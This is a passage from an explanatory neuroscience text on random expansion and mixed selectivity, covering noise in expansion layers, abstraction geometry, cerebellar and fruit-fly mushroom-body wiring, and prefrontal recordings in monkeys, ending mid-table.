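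The sparsest possible code would give each input its own unit. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers this possibility for the fruit fly, whose expansion layer for odours has about 2,000 cells. With such a code, the fly could encode only about 2,000 odours, and would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond. It would also lose the overlap between the codes for similar mixtures, which helps it treat them alike.

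### Noisy clusters and leftover overlaps

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) found that random expansion amplifies the variability among inputs that belong together, and that sparseness makes this worse. In *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky describes inputs that form clusters. Each cluster has a centre, such as the typical activity pattern for one odour, and the actual inputs scatter around it. The readout has to classify every input in a cluster the same way. In one example, a single random layer increased the noise from 0.2 to about 0.6 on the distance scale used above.

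Sompolinsky found that with noisy inputs, the readout's error levelled off as the expansion layer grew, regardless of which of three standard methods was used to train the readout. Without noise, the error kept falling. The noise enters before the expansion, so every unit receives the same corrupted input and their errors do not average out.

Stacking random layers amplifies the noise further. With a coding level of 50%, an initial noise of 0.20 grows to 0.41 after one layer, 0.60 after two and 0.74 after three. Sompolinsky showed that noise of any size eventually approaches 1 in such a stack, at which point the readout performs at chance. Noise can also weaken the mixing itself. In the simulations of *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, selectivity for combinations of variables disappeared faster than selectivity for single variables as input noise increased,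 and the network's performance also fell.

Another problem with a low-dimensional input is that some cluster centres end up closer together in the expansion layer than they would by chance. Two random patterns across 100 inputs typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. Across 1,000 independent units, the typical chance correlation would be only about 0.03. But units that all receive the same 100 inputs keep part of the inputs' correlation, and adding units would reduce only the chance part. The part they keep is about 0.06 at a coding level of 50%, 0.03 at 10% and 0.007 at 1%. Sparse coding therefore reduces these overlaps, but it also amplifies noise, which Sompolinsky regards as the more serious problem.

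Synapses fitted to the clusters can reduce both. The method in Sompolinsky's lecture assigns each cluster a random sparse pattern in the expansion layer. It then strengthens the connections between that pattern and the cluster's centre by a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the activity at its two ends:

*W*ᵢⱼ = *R*ᵢ¹*c*ⱼ¹ + *R*ᵢ²*c*ⱼ² + … + *R*ᵢᴾ*c*ⱼᴾ

Here *c*ⱼ¹ is the activity of input *j* at the centre of cluster 1, *R*ᵢ¹ is 1 if unit *i* belongs to that cluster's assigned pattern and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the number of clusters.

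With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 clusters and a coding level of 1%, a noisy input with 5% of its values flipped still matches its cluster's centre well enough to add 900 to the sum of every unit in the assigned pattern. Each unit also belongs to about ten other patterns, which together add or subtract a random amount of around 100. A threshold of 450 will usually separate the units that should fire from the rest. At a coding level of 50%, the random amount rises to about 700, and no threshold separates them well. Sparseness therefore helps to remove noise when the weights fit the inputs, although it amplifies noise when the weights are random.

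This rule requires the cluster centres, but not how the readout will have to classify them. The model's clusters are also simple balls, and Sompolinsky acknowledges that the sets of patterns produced by real objects have more complicated shapes. In the same lecture, he reports that a circuit could keep random input connections and remove much of the noise after the projection with learned recurrent connections, which draw the activity towards attractors.

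### Generalising to conditions outside the training set

Tolerating noise is an easy kind of generalisation, because the readout has already learned about every condition it faces. An animal may also need to apply what it learned in some conditions to others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measure whether a neural code could support this. They train a linear decoder to report a variable on some conditions and test it on the rest. Their measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, is the average test accuracy over the possible choices of training conditions. They describe a variable as being in an abstract format when this average is significantly above the level for randomly placed patterns.

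Suppose we train a decoder to tell context 1 from context 2 using only trials with stimulus A, then test it on trials with stimulus B. The table gives invented firing rates for two codes. The factorised code represents stimulus and context along separate directions, while the random code has an arbitrary pattern for each combination of stimulus and context.

| Neuron | A in context 1 | A in context 2 | B in context 1 | B in context 2 |
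|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, neuron 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Factorised, neuron 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Random, neuron 1 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Random, neuron 2 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Random, neuron 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

In the factorised code, only neuron 2 distinguishes the training conditions. The decoder learns to assign context 2 when that neuron fires above 10, and it classifies both B conditions correctly. In the random code, only neuron 1 distinguishes the training conditions, and the same threshold of 10 misclassifies both B conditions.

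The random code still carries the context. A decoder trained on all four conditions can use weights of 1, −1 and −1, which give totals of −15, −5, −15 and −5, and a threshold of −10 then separates the contexts perfectly. The first decoder would also get both B conditions right if their patterns were swapped. The two arrangements are equally likely in a purely random code, so its accuracy on the B conditions averages 50%, which is no better than guessing.

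A random expansion is usually less random than this, because similar inputs still produce somewhat similar patterns. Bernardi and colleagues also use a parallelism score, which compares the direction from context 1 to context 2 under stimulus A with the direction between the same contexts under stimulus B. The score is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For the large layer in the first table, it is 0.50 at a coding level of 50%, 0.33 at 10% and 0.14 at 1%. A decoder trained on A could therefore still work on B, but less noise would make it fail in a sparser layer.

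A factorised code has the opposite weakness, since a linear readout cannot compute exclusive-or from it. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, place factorised codes between random patterns, which support many different classifications but generalise poorly, and a one-dimensional code, which generalises well but keeps only the information needed for one task. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses a similar contrast to follow how codes change as monkeys learn.

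The two benefits can coexist to a considerable extent. Lifting one corner of a factorised code, such as the square formed by *a* and *b*, out of its plane makes exclusive-or possible, and if the lift is slight, opposite sides stay nearly parallel. Bernardi and colleagues found signs of such a compromise in 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses changed without warning every 50 to 70 trials, and the context was the set of rules in force.

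The task's eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear decoders could read out nearly all of these splits. Their average accuracy, which the paper calls shattering dimensionality, was about 0.88 in each area after the image appeared. Some variables were in an abstract format at the same time. A perfectly factorised code with the same cross-condition performance would have had a significantly lower average accuracy.

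Ordinary decoding could not show which variables were abstract. After the image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the response to the image, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but cross-condition performance was about 80%.

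The evidence that monkeys depend on the abstract format is weaker. Cross-condition performance for context was significantly lower on error trials, while the drop in ordinary decoding accuracy was not significant. But in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex the two drops were almost the same size, about 0.07 and 0.06, and the estimate for ordinary decoding was just three times as uncertain. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that the monkeys had already seen all the left-out conditions many times, so these conditions were new only to the decoder.

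### When mixing makes a code more reliable

Noise can also arise in the mixed neurons themselves, and nonlinear mixing can protect against it. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman consider stimuli with *K* features, each taking one of *n* values. In a code of order *O*, each neuron responds to one combination of *O* feature values, and the code has a neuron for every such combination. A code of order 1 is purely selective, and one of order *K* has a separate neuron for each complete stimulus.

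The *K* features form (*K* choose *O*) groups of size *O*, and each stimulus activates one neuron per group. The energy cost, measured as the sum of squared firing rates, is therefore (*K* choose *O*) if an active neuron has a rate of 1. Changing one feature affects the (*K*−1 choose *O*−1) groups that include it, and in each of these one neuron falls silent and another starts to fire. The squared distance between the most similar stimuli, per unit of energy, is then

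2 × (*K*−1 choose *O*−1) / (*K* choose *O*) = 2*O*/*K*

More mixing therefore gives more distance for the same energy. The next table applies their error estimate to three features with five values each, 125 stimuli in all. The codes use equal energy, and the noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of one ninth of the square root of that energy.

| Order of the code | Neurons | Squared distance per unit of energy | Estimated error rate |
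|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 15 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 3 (fully mixed) | 125 | 2.00 | 1 in 82 million |

These error rates assume that the noise is Gaussian, independent in every neuron and added after the mixing, and that the decoder always picks the most likely stimulus. The point at which noise is added explains most of the apparent conflict with Babadi and Sompolinsky. Noise added after the mixing stays the same size while the distances between stimuli grow, but noise in the inputs goes through the expansion and grows too. Johnston and colleagues also tested input noise. When it only moved a feature to a neighbouring value, it harmed all the codes equally, but less restricted input noise could give some mixed codes higher error rates than less mixed ones.

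The fully mixed code also makes worse mistakes. All its patterns are equally far apart, so an error is as likely to confuse a stimulus with a completely different one as with a similar one. For a variable such as orientation, where a 10-degree error matters less than a 90-degree error, pure and partly mixed codes could do better when little energy was available. Widening each neuron's response range to cover several neighbouring values reduced this problem.

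Random mixing also requires more neurons. A designed code of order 3 needs exactly 125 of them here, but random wiring will produce some combinations repeatedly before it produces others at all. Even if every random neuron responded to exactly one of the 125 combinations, with all of them equally likely, it would take about 676 neurons on average to cover the full set. Many random threshold units would respond to several combinations or none, so the true number could be much higher. Johnston and colleagues expect learning to reduce the number needed, citing models in which Hebbian plasticity increases mixed selectivity.

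Earlier theories of random mixing favoured less mixing than this one. Johnston and colleagues attribute the difference to two assumptions in those theories, that a fixed number of neurons had random combinations and that each neuron responded when a weighted sum crossed a threshold. Under these assumptions, dimensionality peaks at fairly low orders of mixing instead of rising all the way to *K*. The favourable error rates therefore apply to a complete set of conjunctions, which a random layer of limited size will not usually contain.

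Some evidence suggests that brains mix variables even when the task does not require a readout of the combination. Johnston and colleagues reanalysed 61 neurons from a parietal area of monkeys that were categorising moving dots. On some trials the monkeys also had to make an eye movement that was irrelevant to the category, yet 31 of the neurons responded to combinations of category and eye movement. The brain may mix these variables because doing so makes the code more reliable, but random wiring would also produce such neurons even if they were not useful.

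For a readout, the arrangement of the whole population's patterns matters more than the tuning of any one neuron. Rotating all the patterns together in the space of firing rates can turn pure neurons into linear mixed ones without changing the distances between conditions or, as Bernardi and colleagues note, cross-condition performance. A similar rotation can turn the sparse conjunction code into one in which almost every neuron responds to every stimulus, without changing its error rate under equal, independent noise. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) presents a theory that uses the geometry of population activity to predict how well a linear readout generalises. In a random layer, the coding level strongly affects that geometry by changing how much the patterns overlap, so the layer's usefulness depends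 on statistics that cannot be determined from the tuning of any single unit.

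## Random expansion in the cerebellum and the insect mushroom body

The vertebrate cerebellum and the insect mushroom body both have the layout of a random expansion with a trainable readout. In each, input fibres connect to a much larger number of small cells, which converge on relatively few output neurons. Researchers have traced large parts of both circuits under the electron microscope, so they can check how random the wiring is.

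### From mossy fibres to Purkinje cells

Mossy fibres bring sensory and motor signals into the cerebellum from the spinal cord, the brainstem and, through a relay, the neocortex. The granule cells of the expansion layer take their input from swellings on these fibres called boutons. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues reconstructed a block of mouse cerebellum in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (2022). Their 2021 preprint, *Structured connectivity in the cerebellum enables noise-resilient pattern separation*, reports about three granule cells for every bouton. The granule cells had an average of 4.4 short dendrites, each ending in a claw around a single bouton. A typical bouton supplied about 15 granule cells.

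The granule cell's axon rises towards the surface and splits in two to form a parallel fibre, which passes through the dendrites of many Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells act as the linear readout and are the only output of the cerebellar cortex. In the mouse, each one combines input from tens of thousands of granule cells, although Nguyen and colleagues found synapses in only about half of the granule-Purkinje pairs that touched. For humans, *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (2026) gives 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, and about a million parallel-fibre synapses on each Purkinje cell.

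Golgi cells inhibit the granule cells, which helps set how many of them fire. Each Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre from the inferior olive in the brainstem, and this fibre may carry the teaching signal.

### From projection neurons to output neurons

In the fruit fly, sensory neurons with the same odour receptor send their axons to the same small ball of tissue, called a glomerulus. The fly has 51 glomeruli, which gives it 51 olfactory input channels. About 150 projection neurons carry the signals onwards (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*). Projection neurons of the same type have similar shapes and odour responses in every fly.

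The expansion layer consists of about 2,200 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Like granule cells, they have claws that each wrap around one bouton. Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 5.2 claws per cell and cite earlier estimates of six to eight inputs. A Kenyon cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together, and a large inhibitory neuron called APL receives input from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them. As a result, each odour activates only a small share of the Kenyon cells.

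About 44 output neurons receive input from the Kenyon cells and influence whether the fly approaches or avoids an odour. Dopamine neurons signal events such as shock or sugar and change the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. The fly can therefore learn about an odour without changing the connections that determine which Kenyon cells respond to it.

Random expansion in the mushroom body also applies to visual input. In *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues (2024) examined the 8% of Kenyon cells that receive mainly visual input and found that individual cells sample sparse, random combinations of visual channels.

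### What Marr and Albus proposed

David Marr's *A theory of cerebellar cortex* (1969) and James Albus's *A theory of cerebellar function* (1971) both proposed that granule cells sample mossy fibres more or less at random and respond to combinations of them, which lets a Purkinje cell learn to tell similar mossy-fibre patterns apart.

In Marr's version, a granule cell fires only when enough of its few inputs are active together. Golgi cells raise this threshold when mossy fibre activity is high, which keeps the number of active granule cells small. The climbing fibre signals to the Purkinje cell that the present situation calls for a particular elementary movement. Synapses onto the Purkinje cell from granule cells active at that moment become stronger, and afterwards the situation can trigger the response without the climbing fibre input.

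Albus agreed with Marr about the expansion but argued that learning must mainly weaken the synapses from parallel fibres onto Purkinje cells. He treated the Purkinje cell as a perceptron, with the climbing fibre carrying an error signal. Weakening these synapses can still produce a movement, because Purkinje cells inhibit their target neurons, which can fire more when the Purkinje cells fire less. Later experiments showed that activating parallel fibres together with the climbing fibre usually weakens the synapses, as Albus predicted, although other conditions strengthen them.

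The climbing fibre's role has been disputed ever since. Najafi and Medina (2013), in *Beyond “all-or-nothing” climbing fibers*, describe the objection that a signal that seems either on or off carries too little information to teach anything precise. They reply that the signal's effect in the Purkinje cell is graded. The dispute is about how the readout learns, and either answer is compatible with random expansion.

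### Why a few inputs may be enough

A granule cell has only about four inputs and a Kenyon cell about seven, while a cortical neuron has thousands. The reason for such small numbers is not obvious, because more inputs allow more elaborate combinations. Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017) explained them in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* by calculating how the dimensionality of the expansion layer depends on the number of inputs per cell. In their model, dimensionality peaked at about the numbers that anatomists had found for both cell types.

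Their measure was the participation ratio. For *M* cells with equally variable responses, it depends only on the number of cells and on *q*, the average squared correlation between the responses of two different cells:

PR = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*q*)

If no two cells are correlated, PR equals *M*. If *q* is above zero, each extra cell raises PR by less, and PR levels off at 1/*q*. The best wiring therefore keeps correlations low while still providing enough cells.

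Cells with a single input each are poor at this, because many of them copy the same channel. Giving each cell two or more inputs allows many more combinations and leaves far fewer exact copies. But if every cell receives a large fraction of the inputs, any two cells share many inputs and tend to fire together. Inhibition can remove much of this shared activity.

The following table shows both effects in a simplified layer with 50 independent input channels, whose activity is normally distributed. Each cell adds its randomly chosen inputs with equal weights and fires for 10% of stimuli. The layer always has 14,000 connections in total, so more inputs per cell means fewer cells. In the last column, each cell also receives inhibition that cancels the average activity of the channels.

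| Inputs per cell | Cells | Participation ratio, no inhibition | Participation ratio, with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 172 | 183 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 201 | 271 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 144 | 295 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 93 | 293 |
| 25 | 560 | 15 | 233 |

The peak is near four inputs without inhibition and near seven with it. Its exact position means little, since the curve with inhibition is almost flat between five and ten. The peak also depends on treating connections as a limited resource. If the layer always had 2,000 cells, however many connections they used, the participation ratio with inhibition would rise from 295 at seven inputs to 332 at 25. The model explains why a few inputs do nearly as well as many more, and the need to limit wiring then favours the few.

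Other modeling studies reached a similar conclusion using different measures of success. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, asked which networks could make activity sparse without losing information, and found that those with few connections per cell did so over the widest range of input activity. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, gave their model correlated inputs, measured how quickly a classifier learned from the expanded patterns, and again found that few connections were essential.

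Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring becomes better when a teaching signal can adjust the input connections themselves, because a cell can then learn which of its many inputs to use. This would help explain why Purkinje cells have so many more inputs than granule cells.

Differences between individual flies also test the theory. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares the wiring diagrams of two brains, one of which has more Kenyon cells of the main γ type. Each of those cells sampled fewer odour channels, and the dimensionality model predicted a lower optimal number of channels per cell for that brain. But the comparison covers only two brains, and another type of Kenyon cell seemed to compensate partly by weakening its inputs.

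*Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that when experimenters change the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells, the number of claws per Kenyon cell hardly changes, and the projection neurons adjust their number of boutons to match. Fly Kenyon cells may therefore have a roughly suitable number of inputs built in, rather than a mechanism that finds the optimum in each brain.

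### How random is the wiring?

The main early evidence for random wiring in the fly came from Caron and colleagues in 2013. They labelled the inputs to one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and found no organisation in the combinations, although some channels had more connections than others. Zheng and colleagues point out that this method identified only about half of each cell's inputs, and that pooling cells from different flies could hide structure that varied between them. The results ruled out a strict wiring plan common to all flies, but not weaker biases.

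Zheng and colleagues looked for those biases in a single adult brain. They traced the inputs to 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells and compared the result with 10,000 simulated networks that connected each claw to a randomly selected bouton. In the real brain, a group of projection neuron types that mostly respond to food odours converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. The group supplied 1,916 claws, compared with about 1,422 in the simulations.

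Much of this structure probably comes from where the axons grow. Projection neurons in the food group tend to branch close to one another, so a nearby Kenyon cell can easily receive input from several of them. The cell could still connect at random to the boutons within reach, but those boutons would not be an even mix of all the projection neurons. The bias was concentrated in two of the three main Kenyon cell classes and almost absent in the third.

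In simulations, the bias made the observed network worse than a random one at discriminating odours, except when all of the signal came through the food-related group. This fits the earlier point that the statistics of random wiring determine which distinctions a readout can learn easily. A fly might benefit from devoting more of its Kenyon cells to food odours, even if it discriminates other odours less well, but Zheng and colleagues say that more theory and experiments are needed to establish the effect on memory.

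The mouse cerebellum also departs from simple randomness. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of granule cells shared two or more boutons more often than in random models constrained by the anatomy. The most connected third of boutons had four times as many granule cell partners as the least connected third. In the output layer, neighbouring Purkinje cells formed groups that received similar granule cell inputs.

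Shared inputs should make granule cells more correlated and so lower the dimensionality of the layer. In simulations, this happened only when the input patterns were very different from one another. For similar patterns, the reconstructed network had higher dimensionality than a random one, because several granule cells received the same inputs and amplified small changes in them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the redundancy makes the circuit more resistant to noise with negligible loss of capacity. Departures from random wiring may therefore address the noise problem of a purely random layer.

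Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*. They examined 53 granule cells in a different part of the mouse cerebellum and found that the cells shared boutons less often than expected by chance. They suggest that the two regions may follow different rules. The granule cells averaged four inputs each, as in earlier work.

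This contrast is open to doubt because the analysis includes only the 166 boutons that at least one of the 53 cells contacts. If the random model draws from the same 166, as the description of the method implies, it will leave about 46 of them without a partner, if distance is ignored, and concentrate the connections on the other 120. The model would then overestimate how much sharing to expect by chance. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their volume was small and that many connections ran beyond its edges, so a larger reconstruction of the same region could settle the question.

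They also report that some granule cells prefer one of two molecular classes of mossy fibre. They counted a cell as preferring a class if its share of inputs from that class was higher than in 90% of random simulations. About five of the 53 cells should meet this criterion for each class by chance. Eleven cells met it for the more common class, which is modest evidence for a specialised group, but only two met it for the rarer class, which is no evidence for one.

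These studies found biased sampling, but none found a wiring plan that prescribes each cell's inputs. A biased random layer is still a random expansion, although the original assumption that every input is equally likely to reach every cell is wrong in the fly and probably in the mouse.

### Granule cells are busier than Marr expected

Marr's and Albus's models require sparse granule cell activity to keep patterns distinct, but for decades few researchers could record from enough of these tiny cells to check whether their activity is sparse. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* reviews recordings from several behaviours in which granule cell activity was much denser than these models assumed. Many of the cells also responded alike, which suggests a low-dimensional code.

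Some granule cells may not mix very different signals. *Cerebellar cortical neuron responses evoked from the spinal border cell tract* reports that stimulating a single pathway from the spinal cord made the most responsive granule cells fire at about 260 spikes per second. This rate would make sense if most or all of their mossy fibres came from that pathway, but the experimenters could not confirm this because they could not record the separate inputs. If so, these cells would relay one kind of signal strongly and contribute little to combining signals from distant sources.

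*Cerebellar granule cell axons support high-dimensional representations* (2021) reports recordings from hundreds of parallel fibres during spontaneous behaviour. The fibres' activity was high-dimensional and showed little fine-scale spatial organisation. Activity in different behavioural states, such as moving and resting, lay along directions at right angles, so a Purkinje cell could in principle learn about one state with little interference from the other.

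Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the two sets of recordings may differ in measured dimensionality partly because they sampled different cells. Granule cells with neighbouring cell bodies often share mossy fibres, so recordings from one small patch tend to show correlated activity. Parallel fibres are long, and those at any one spot come from granule cells scattered across the tissue. A Purkinje cell receives input from parallel fibres, so recordings from the fibres are closer to what it receives.

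An animal's behaviour also limits the dimensionality that can be measured. If the animal repeats one movement throughout a session, its granule cell activity can vary only along the few dimensions that the movement engages, even if the wiring could support more. Low dimensionality in a simple task is therefore weak evidence against the expansion theory, and high dimensionality during free behaviour partly reflects how varied the behaviour is.

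Dense activity is a separate problem because it lowers the participation ratio. In the simplified layer above, with 2,000 cells, four inputs per cell and no inhibition, the ratio is 193 at a coding level of 10% but only 95 at 50%. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) argues that this need not matter. Earlier theorists tested their models by assigning random categories to random patterns, a task that suits sparse codes. In limb control, similar situations usually call for similar commands, so it helps to generalise, which dense codes do better. For such smooth tasks, the best coding level is substantially higher than the classical models predict.

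The best number of inputs per cell depended much less on the task and stayed small in every case they considered. The anatomical part of the theory is therefore more secure than its prediction about activity. The theory is also harder to refute with recordings alone, since either sparse or dense activity could be optimal for some task. A stronger test would be to estimate how smooth a mapping a particular behaviour requires, then predict the coding level before measuring it.

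### Making Kenyon cells less sparse

In *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested the importance of sparse activity more directly in the fly by disrupting the feedback loop between the Kenyon cells and APL. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odour, and the responses to different odours overlapped more. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar odours apart, but not similar ones.

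The theory predicts this result. An output neuron can separate two odours as long as each activates enough cells that the other doesn't. When activity is dense, dissimilar odours still activate many such cells, but similar odours activate few. Since the flies still learned normally about dissimilar odours, the manipulation is also unlikely to have simply stopped them from smelling or remembering.

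Removing the inhibition changed both sparseness and correlation, so the experiment does not separate their effects. It also does not test whether the wiring needs to be random, since a carefully designed layer would probably be impaired in the same way without inhibition. A direct test of randomness would have to change which inputs each Kenyon cell receives while keeping the coding level constant.

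### Different wiring in every fly

Biologists can match many individual neurons in one fly to their counterparts in another. The same types of projection neuron recur from fly to fly, but the input combinations of individual Kenyon cells do not. Zheng and colleagues cite recordings of 23 Kenyon cells across 27 flies in which only two cells had identical responses. If each Kenyon cell received five different channels out of 51, there would be about 2.3 million possible combinations. With all combinations equally likely and only 2,200 cells, a particular combination would appear in roughly one mushroom body in a thousand.

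If a Kenyon cell's inputs differ in this way from fly to fly, evolution cannot have tuned that cell to a particular odour. Natural selection could act on a cell's response to vinegar only if the response recurred from one generation to the next, and the fly's offspring have no corresponding cell that responds the same way.

Learning can make a Kenyon cell's firing affect behaviour within one fly's lifetime. If the cell fires when vinegar precedes a shock, dopamine changes its synapses onto the output neurons, and its firing then helps to make the fly avoid vinegar. In another fly, different cells will do this. Flies can even learn without an odour, as Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) found in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, when experimenters artificially generate the activity patterns in the inputs to the mushroom body.

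The argument applies only to individual cells and particular odours. Evolution could have favoured the bias towards food channels that Zheng and colleagues found, and with it a class of Kenyon cells more likely to respond to food. It could also have favoured the number of claws, the strength of inhibition and the layer's general ability to separate odours, all of which recur from fly to fly.

Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that output neurons respond similarly in different individuals even without learning, because each combines input from so many Kenyon cells. Suppose one odour activates each of 2,000 cells with a probability of 10% and another does so with a probability of 5%. If the cells respond independently, the first odour will activate about 200 cells in any fly, give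 or take 13, and the second about 100, give or take 10. An output neuron that adds up their activity will respond more to the first odour in nearly every fly, even though the active cells differ between flies. Evolution could therefore have shaped an innate response to an odour through the number of Kenyon cells it activates, without specifying which ones.

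## Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex and how learning reshapes it

The prefrontal cortex helps animals follow rules and keep information in mind. The evidence for mixed selectivity there comes mainly from recordings of neural activity, not from wiring diagrams like those of the fly. Random and learned wiring can produce similar responses, so it is harder to tell from recordings how random the mixing is.

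### Twenty-four conditions in a memory task

In 2013, researchers helped change opinion about mixed selectivity by reanalysing earlier recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them and their order. After a delay, it performed one of two tasks. In the recognition task, it saw a second sequence and released a bar if this matched the first. In the recall task, it saw three objects and had to look at the two remembered ones in the correct order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks.

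Many of the neurons responded to combinations of these variables. One fired most when object C came first, and it fired more strongly in the recognition task than in the recall task. Another fired most when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

The researchers tested whether the population carried information that the usual analysis of single neurons would miss. That analysis compares, for example, a neuron's average response across all recall trials with its average across all recognition trials. The researchers added noise to every neuron's responses to make these two averages equal while preserving differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify the task. Its accuracy began at chance and rose during the trial as the monkey saw more objects. It also rose with the number of neurons, towards the accuracy for the unaltered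 data. The same method gave similar results for the identities of the two objects.

Because each neuron has the same average response in the two tasks, any weighted sum of these neurons does too. A linear readout therefore cannot exceed a threshold in all 12 recall conditions and stay below it in all 12 recognition conditions, but it can classify 23 of the 24 correctly. For example, the sum could be 1 in every recall condition, −1 in 11 recognition conditions and 23 in the last one, which gives both tasks an average of 1.

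To estimate dimensionality, the researchers counted how many of the possible classifications of the 24 conditions a linear classifier could produce from the recorded activity. They trained it on some trials and tested it on others, then took the logarithm:

*d* = log₂ *N*

Here *N* is the number of classifications the classifier could produce. If it could produce all 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, *d* would be 24. During the delay after the second object, the estimate of *d* rose as the classifier received input from more neurons, and levelled off near 24. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same noise level, it stayed below 8. Such neurons can supply at most eight independent directions: three for the first object, three for the second, one for the task and one for the threshold.

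This logarithm measures how many classifications are possible, which is not quite the number of independent directions. For 24 noise-free conditions in general position, 12 dimensions already allow half of all classifications by Cover's formula, which would give *d* = 23. An estimate near 24 therefore does not prove that the activity spreads over 24 directions. The large gap between the recorded and simulated neurons is more reliable, because the researchers used the same procedure for both.

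Most of the neurons responded to many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the estimate of dimensionality. The researchers therefore concluded that the high dimensionality did not come mainly from neurons that each responded to only one condition, although a population of such neurons can also have high dimensionality.

The researchers built the populations they analysed by combining neurons from different sessions as if they had been active on the same trials. This discards any fluctuations the neurons shared, but they found that the loss had little effect on decoding. For populations larger than 237 neurons, they created extra neurons by relabelling the objects, so that one neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became another's responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that relabelling did not introduce artificial dimensions, but the estimates for large populations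 still assume that the brain contains neurons with similar patterns of mixing for other arrangements of the objects.

### When the monkeys made mistakes

If nonlinear mixing helps a monkey respond correctly, it should be weaker when the monkey makes an error. The researchers tested this in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. For the 121 neurons with enough error trials, the estimated dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately when the monkey went on to make an error. The population still encoded the objects on error trials, but a linear readout could produce fewer classifications from its activity.

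The researchers then separated each neuron's response into a linear and a nonlinear part. Dimensionality still fell on error trials when they removed the linear part, but the difference between correct and error trials almost disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part. Changes in average firing rate, trial-to-trial variability and coding level did not explain the result.

This link to behaviour is a correlation, because nobody weakened the mixing to test whether errors increased. A lapse in attention could both disrupt the mixing and cause the error. The researchers suggest that signals unrelated to the task varied more on error trials. Such signals affect neurons with strong nonlinear mixing more than they affect linear responses, which would explain why a decoder could still identify the objects.

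Dang and colleagues found no such drop in a different memory task. Their two monkeys saw a white square, waited three seconds and saw a second square. If both squares were in the same place, the monkeys had to keep looking at the centre of the screen; otherwise, they had to look at the second square. The researchers counted a neuron as having nonlinear mixed selectivity if its location preference depended on whether a square came first or second.

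The strength of this interaction was the same on correct and error trials. Dang and colleagues measured it with an F-ratio, which compares the size of an effect with the noise and averages about 1 when there is no effect. Across 167 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the mean was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials, which suggests that there was hardly any nonlinear mixing in this sample for errors to reduce. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this low level may have hidden a further decline, and that they had fewer error trials than correct ones. Their result therefore does not contradict the earlier one, but it shows that monkeys can perform a memory task with little mixing of this kind.

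### Random networks compared with real neurons

The amount of nonlinear mixing varies greatly between experiments. The table compares three sets of recordings and gives a rough estimate of how many neurons would pass the statistical test by chance. The first row comes from 90 of the neurons in the two-object memory task.

| Recordings | Area | Neurons with nonlinear mixing | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
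| Two-object memory task | Lateral prefrontal | 46 of 90 (51%) | 17 |
| Dang and colleagues | Dorsolateral prefrontal | 35 of 404 (9%) | 20 |
| Dang and colleagues | Posterior parietal | 29 of 654 (4%) | 33 |
| Search for a rewarded target | Anterior cingulate | 28 of 85 (33%) | 1 or 2 |

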